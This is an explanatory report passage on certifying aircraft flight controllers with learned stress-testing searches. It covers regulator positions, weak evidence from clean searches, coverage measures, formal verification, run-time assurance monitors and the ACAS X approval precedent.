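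Other rules cover how the aircraft flies when nothing has failed. When it slows gradually, the stall warning must begin at least 5 knots or 5 percent above the stall speed, whichever is greater. In a wings-level stall, the aircraft may not roll more than about 20 degrees before it recovers. Test pilots demonstrate this in flight, but they can't do so in the usual way if software prevents the stall. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore writes special conditions for such aircraft. For the Airbus A350, the stall protection must stop pilots from stalling the aircraft by manoeuvring and guard against stalls caused by gusts and wind shear at low speed. A worst-case search over stick commands and gusts tests for almost exactly these stalls.

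Airliners must carry equipment that warns of terrain, but no civil rule requires automatic recovery. Military services certify their own aircraft, though civil and military certification overlap. Weiser, for example, based the performance requirements for the solar-powered HAP-alpha partly on a specification for military flight controls and took the gust shape from the European civil rule.

### Where the regulators stand in late 2026

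Neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) seems to have explicitly accepted or ruled out learned search as certification evidence. Their work on AI mostly concerns learned software used in operation, whereas an adversary that tests a conventional autopilot is not part of the software that flies.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March, and the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation. Technical guidance is further ahead. In 2024, Konatala and colleagues complained that EASA's guidelines left out the more autonomous systems they were testing, but in June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers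 reinforcement learning and operations without a person present.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications and settles new questions with each applicant. In its roadmap for AI safety, it calls for using existing safety requirements. It also calls for separate methods for "learned" systems (which stay fixed in service) and "learning" systems (which keep changing). On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the FAA adds that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems. These positions are compatible, since a manufacturer can meet the same safety requirement with a new kind of evidence. But the agency has not yet said in general terms what that evidence should be, and at the end of September it had no draft aircraft certification policy open for comment.

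Some safety targets are also unsettled. The Air Current reported that the FAA had postponed until mid-2026 its policy on target safety levels for winged electric aircraft that take off vertically. Braun and colleagues used a learned search to find a design mistake on an aircraft of this general type.

The main industry standard is also late. Two committees, one American and one European, are writing ARP6983/ED-324 for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026, but the European committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only supervised learning with no changes after deployment. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) also limits that issue to functions at level C or below, so a developer couldn't use it for a learned stall-protection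 system whose failure might destroy the aircraft. The committees have left reinforcement learning to a later issue, and a study of what the standard would need to cover it is due in June 2027.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) comes closest to discussing this kind of testing. It lists robustness testing among the evidence a developer should supply, and suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions. Learned search could provide some of that evidence, though the paper doesn't mention it.

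The same paper suggests how regulators might treat the search software. An AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if a safety activity relies on the output without that check. Replaying the disturbances verifies a crash that the adversary found, but there is no equivalent check for a search that found none, so a manufacturer that relied on such a result would probably have to qualify the tool.

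### From a stress test to a safety claim

Suppose a manufacturer argues that ground collisions and stalls are rare enough because a stress test estimated their probability and the estimate was low. The argument assumes that:

- the failure measures include every dangerous outcome
- the disturbance model matches operation
- the search would have found the failures that exist
- the simulator behaves like the aircraft

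*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) presents a framework for building safety arguments about learned controllers and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. A learned flight controller would need a similar argument, but a wrong assumption would have much more severe consequences.

**Failure measures.** Manufacturers already list dangerous outcomes early in a design, in a functional hazard assessment. A tester can check that each hazard on the list has a robustness measure. Most of the F-16 searches would fail this check because they don't score overload, and many don't score stall. None of them scores a needless recovery. The list can still omit a hazard that nobody has thought of, so it makes sense for an engineer to also check some of the flights that passed for strange behavior.

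The disturbance model is probably the weakest assumption behind a claim about probability, because the result depends so much on how long sensor errors are assumed to last. A manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by claiming only that the aircraft stays inside its envelope in every gust up to a given size. That claim requires a limit on gust size, but not how often gusts of each size occur.

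N random flights without a crash give the 3/N bound on the crash probability, but a learned search that finds no crash doesn't give a bound on its own. The manufacturer has to show in some other way that the search can find rare failures.

Flight tests can check the simulator in conditions that are safe to fly, but many failures occur outside those conditions. Engineers also have to track software versions, because the stress-test results apply only to the control law that was tested.

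These doubts matter more than the precision of the estimate. Suppose the calculated failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the manufacturer is 95 percent sure of each assumption. If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one assumption is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. If the true probability in that case is 10⁻⁶, the overall probability is

0.81 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.19 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁷

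This is almost 200 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so running more simulations would hardly change it. Just to bring the second term down to 10⁻⁹, the manufacturer would have to be 99.9 percent sure that all the assumptions were right.

### Why a clean search is weak evidence

One crash is enough to disprove the claim that an aircraft never crashes under certain conditions. Corso and colleagues point out that a concrete counterexample can show any violation of a safety property, which is a requirement that some bad event never happens. A crash found in simulation may be due to an error in the simulator, but it gives engineers something specific to investigate.

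A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because how much it shows depends on how good the search was. Suppose engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that a control law has a serious flaw. If their search would find such a flaw 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If the search would find it only 40 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 6 percent.

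The lower figure is plausible. In the F-16 comparison by Delecki and colleagues, adaptive stress testing seems to have worked in only about two of five training runs. Repeating a search with different random seeds helps if the misses are due to chance. Five independent attempts, each with a 40 percent chance of success, would all miss only 8 percent of the time. But if the adversary can't produce the necessary disturbance, such as a frozen sensor, all five will miss.

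### Measuring what a search has covered

A search that found no failures would be more convincing if the tester could show how much it had covered. The most familiar measure is code coverage, the fraction of the software that the tests have executed. Weiser used it to judge the completeness of automated tests for HAP-alpha. Code coverage can reveal a control mode that no test has entered, but it provides little information about timing. When a roll error makes the F-16 pull up late, the controller may execute the same lines of code as in a good recovery.

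Another approach is to measure how densely the tests fill the space of possible disturbances. This works for a few quantities, such as starting altitude and dive angle, but not for the 1,200 sensor errors in an F-16 flight, because trying just two values of each in every combination would take more than 10³⁶¹ flights.

Testers can get a more manageable measure by grouping flights according to what the aircraft did. Six ranges each for dive angle, airspeed, bank at the start of the pull-up and peak angle of attack would give 1,296 combinations. If the search has never produced a physically possible combination, such as a steep bank with a high angle of attack, testers can direct the next search towards it.

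For failures, a simple formula from statistics estimates how much is still missing. If a tester draws n failures at random from the failure distribution and sorts them into groups, the probability that the next failure belongs to a new group is roughly

(number of groups with exactly one member) / n

For example, if 1,000 crashes include four that are each the only one of their kind, about 0.4 percent of the failure probability probably comes from kinds of crash the tester hasn't seen. This calculation would work for the roughly 1,100 crashes in Delecki and colleagues' ten million random flights, but not for crashes found by an adversary. An adversary that had settled on one failure mode would produce no one-of-a-kind crashes, so the formula would give a misleading zero.

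Testers can also plant known faults in a copy of the controller, such as a missing limit or a wrong sign, and see whether the search finds them. If it finds all of 20 planted faults, they can be 95 percent confident that it would find at least 86 percent of faults like those. The planted faults need to be hard to find, and the person running the search shouldn't know what they are. Faults modelled on past accidents would be a good start. This seems the most useful addition for certification, because when a search finds no failures, certifiers still need to know how likely it was to miss one, and planting faults measures that directly, at least for the kinds of fault in the sample.

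### Formal verification

A mathematical proof can cover every case, including ones that a search would miss. Reachability analysis is a common way to construct such a proof for flight control. It starts with a set of possible aircraft states and calculates a larger set certain to contain every state the aircraft could reach in the next instant. Repeating this calculation gives a widening tube that contains all possible flights in the model. If the tube never touches the ground, none of those flights can hit the ground.

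The tube is usually wider than necessary because exact sets are too complicated to calculate, so after a few seconds it may touch the ground even though no flight would. The analyst can then divide the starting set into smaller pieces, but dividing the ranges of the six F-16 aerodynamic coefficients into ten parts each gives a million. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, write that formal methods often need strong assumptions and have difficulty with complex, high-dimensional problems.

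Results on the F-16 benchmark so far are mostly negative. There seems to be no published proof that the full 16-variable recovery works throughout any of the wider test cases. There can't be one for the annual competition's version, because several search tools reliably find starting attitudes that lead to a crash. A proof would have to cover a smaller range of attitudes or a better controller. Searches are useful because they can quickly show where not to attempt a proof.

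Random noise is also hard to handle in a proof. Gaussian errors have no maximum, so the analyst has to choose a limit and prove safety for every error within it. An F-16 flight has 1,200 errors, and the limit has to be about 7.2 standard deviations to keep the chance that any of them exceeds it below 10⁻⁹. The proof would then have to cover a flight in which every error was that large and in the worst direction. The F-16 already crashes about once in 10,000 flights with ordinary noise, so the proof would fail.

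Even a successful proof applies only to the model, and the real X-62A exceeded a load-factor limit that its design model could not exceed. This problem is smaller for software alone, because the proof can cover the same code that runs on the aircraft. A supplement to DO-178C already lets manufacturers replace some software tests with formal analysis.

Researchers have also used ACAS X to try out proof methods. They compressed its large decision tables into neural networks, then used verification tools to check the networks' advice. One property they checked is that the network always advises climbing or staying above when both aircraft are in level flight and the other aircraft is lower. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, this work helped start the field of neural network verification. A proof of this kind covers every input in the range checked, but it shows only that the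 advice is sensible. Whether the aircraft avoid each other also depends on pilots and sensors.

### Run-time assurance

Designers can add a simple monitor that takes over when a complicated controller is about to do something dangerous, instead of proving that the controller is safe. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The monitor predicts whether a backup manoeuvre would still work, and switches to it just before it wouldn't. Auto GCAS monitors the human pilot in much the same way, and Guardrails on the X-62A blends in its backup gradually.

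Adding a monitor and a backup moves most of the safety argument from the controller to the monitor, the backup and the sensors they use. These can fail mainly by taking over too late, taking over when nothing is wrong, or acting on false data. An extra layer of protection can also cause an accident, as it did on Qantas Flight 72.

A stress test of the monitor doesn't need the original controller. If the monitor is supposed to keep the aircraft safe whatever the controller does, the tester can let an adversary issue the commands. The results then apply to any controller with the same command limits, including a neural network that its developers retrain every month. Engineers would have to repeat the test only after changing the monitor, the backup or the aircraft. But an adversary can issue commands that no reasonable controller would, and designing for these may make the monitor intervene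 too early.

Valentin and colleagues built a monitor for an automatic landing system. The system uses a neural network to estimate the position of each runway corner in a camera image and the uncertainty of each estimate. From these estimates, the software works out where the aircraft must be, calculates where the corners should appear from there, and compares the calculated positions with the estimated ones. If the mismatch is too large for the estimated uncertainty, the monitor rejects the image. This can catch an error in one corner's position even when the network gives it low uncertainty.

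Checking the runway corners against the aircraft's estimated position and orientation can't catch every error. The four corners have eight image coordinates, and the estimate uses up six of them, leaving only two independent checks. If the network shifts all four corners together, as it might if it detected a parallel taxiway instead of the runway, the false corners could fit a false position almost perfectly. A search for dangerous landings should therefore concentrate on errors that leave the mismatch small.

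### How ACAS X gained acceptance

Simulation played a large part in the approval of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that many of the first learned searches tested. Its developers had little choice but to rely on simulation, because jets fly about 75 million hours a year worldwide, and confirming a collision rate below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from experience would take 40 years without a collision.

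*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes the route to approval:

1. Researchers built statistical models of how aircraft meet, using nine months of radar data from much of the continental US.
2. The developers simulated large numbers of encounters and spent 15 months adjusting the logic to balance safety against needless alerts. They used stress tests to look for weaknesses.
3. They flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, and used the data to correct the simulation.
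4. Airline pilots flew with the system in normal operations for nine months.
5. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, pilots, controllers and operators reviewed the results, including some from independent evaluators, and agreed a standard that contains the logic as computer code.
6. Regulators issued instructions for building equipment to the standard, and approve its installation on each type of aircraft.

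Even after all the simulation, the scripted encounter flights revealed several performance issues, and the nine months of operation led to changes in the traffic alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. A flight control programme that relied on simulation alone would miss problems of this kind.

In their review, Valentin and colleagues call black-box failure analysis an important part of the safety case for ACAS X. The term covers random simulation and probability estimates as well as learned search. Katz and Kochenderfer, two of the reviewers, helped develop these methods. The review gives no example of a regulator accepting a learned search that found no failures as proof of safety. ACAS X is therefore a good precedent for using learned search to improve a design and support other evidence, but not for relying on it alone.

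The main safety measure, the risk ratio, also made the simulations easier to trust. Regulators accept this ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It stays the same even if the encounter model makes all near collisions twice as common as they really are. Developers of a ground collision avoidance system could use a similar ratio, dividing crashes with automatic recovery by crashes without it. The model would still need a realistic mix of dives, because a system that recovers well from shallow dives may do badly in steep ones.

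Other parts of the process would be harder to copy. One collision avoidance standard serves many types of aircraft, which spreads the cost of the radar study and the committee's work, whereas a flight control law is usually specific to one type. Near collisions also depend mainly on where aircraft are and how fast they are moving, while a stall depends on aerodynamics that simulators predict poorly.

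The way ACAS X is monitored after approval would be easier to copy. Each time it advises a pilot to manoeuvre, it broadcasts a message that researchers and regulators can collect. If every automatic recovery or envelope-protection activation left a similar record, engineers could check the disturbance model against thousands of real events, most of them harmless.

### Who chooses the disturbances and accepts the failures

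A manufacturer that chooses its own disturbance model can make an aircraft look much safer with a small change, such as slightly weaker gusts. It could make that change in good faith, because flight data are unlikely to show which of two such similar models is more accurate.

Weiser had to make such a choice for HAP-alpha. The European rule gives a reference gust speed, and Weiser halved it at low altitude because the aircraft would fly only in closely watched weather and for few hours in total. That is reasonable for an experimental aircraft with no one on board. For a passenger aircraft, the controller's designers shouldn't be able to make that decision alone.

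Researchers built the ACAS X encounter models from real traffic data and have published many of them for anyone to use. A better arrangement would be for a standards committee to build and publish models of gusts, sensor faults and pilot responses in the same way, and fix them before the search for failures begins. Manufacturers could add disturbances specific to their aircraft, such as a fault in an unusual sensor, but would need the regulator's agreement to remove any. Testers could still search for failures outside the models, as long as nobody presented the results as likely.

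Someone also has to decide which of the failures found are acceptable. In civil certification, the manufacturer proposes an answer and the regulator accepts or rejects it. The US military's system safety standard links the decision to the size of the risk. It rates a hazard "serious" if the hazard could destroy an aircraft and has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand over the aircraft's life. A programme manager can't accept such a hazard without approval from a more senior official.

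A system can be acceptable even if it sometimes fails. Regulators approved ACAS X because it made flying safer overall, although in some encounters no advice from it could prevent a collision. By the same reasoning, a ground collision avoidance system could be acceptable even if it sometimes activates when recovery is impossible. But a system that flies a healthy aircraft into another would be unacceptable, even if it saved more aircraft than it destroyed, because the first requirement for Auto GCAS is to do no harm. Testers should therefore report the crashes a system caused separately from those it failed to prevent, and someone who isn't responsible for delivering the aircraft on time should decide whether the system is acceptable.
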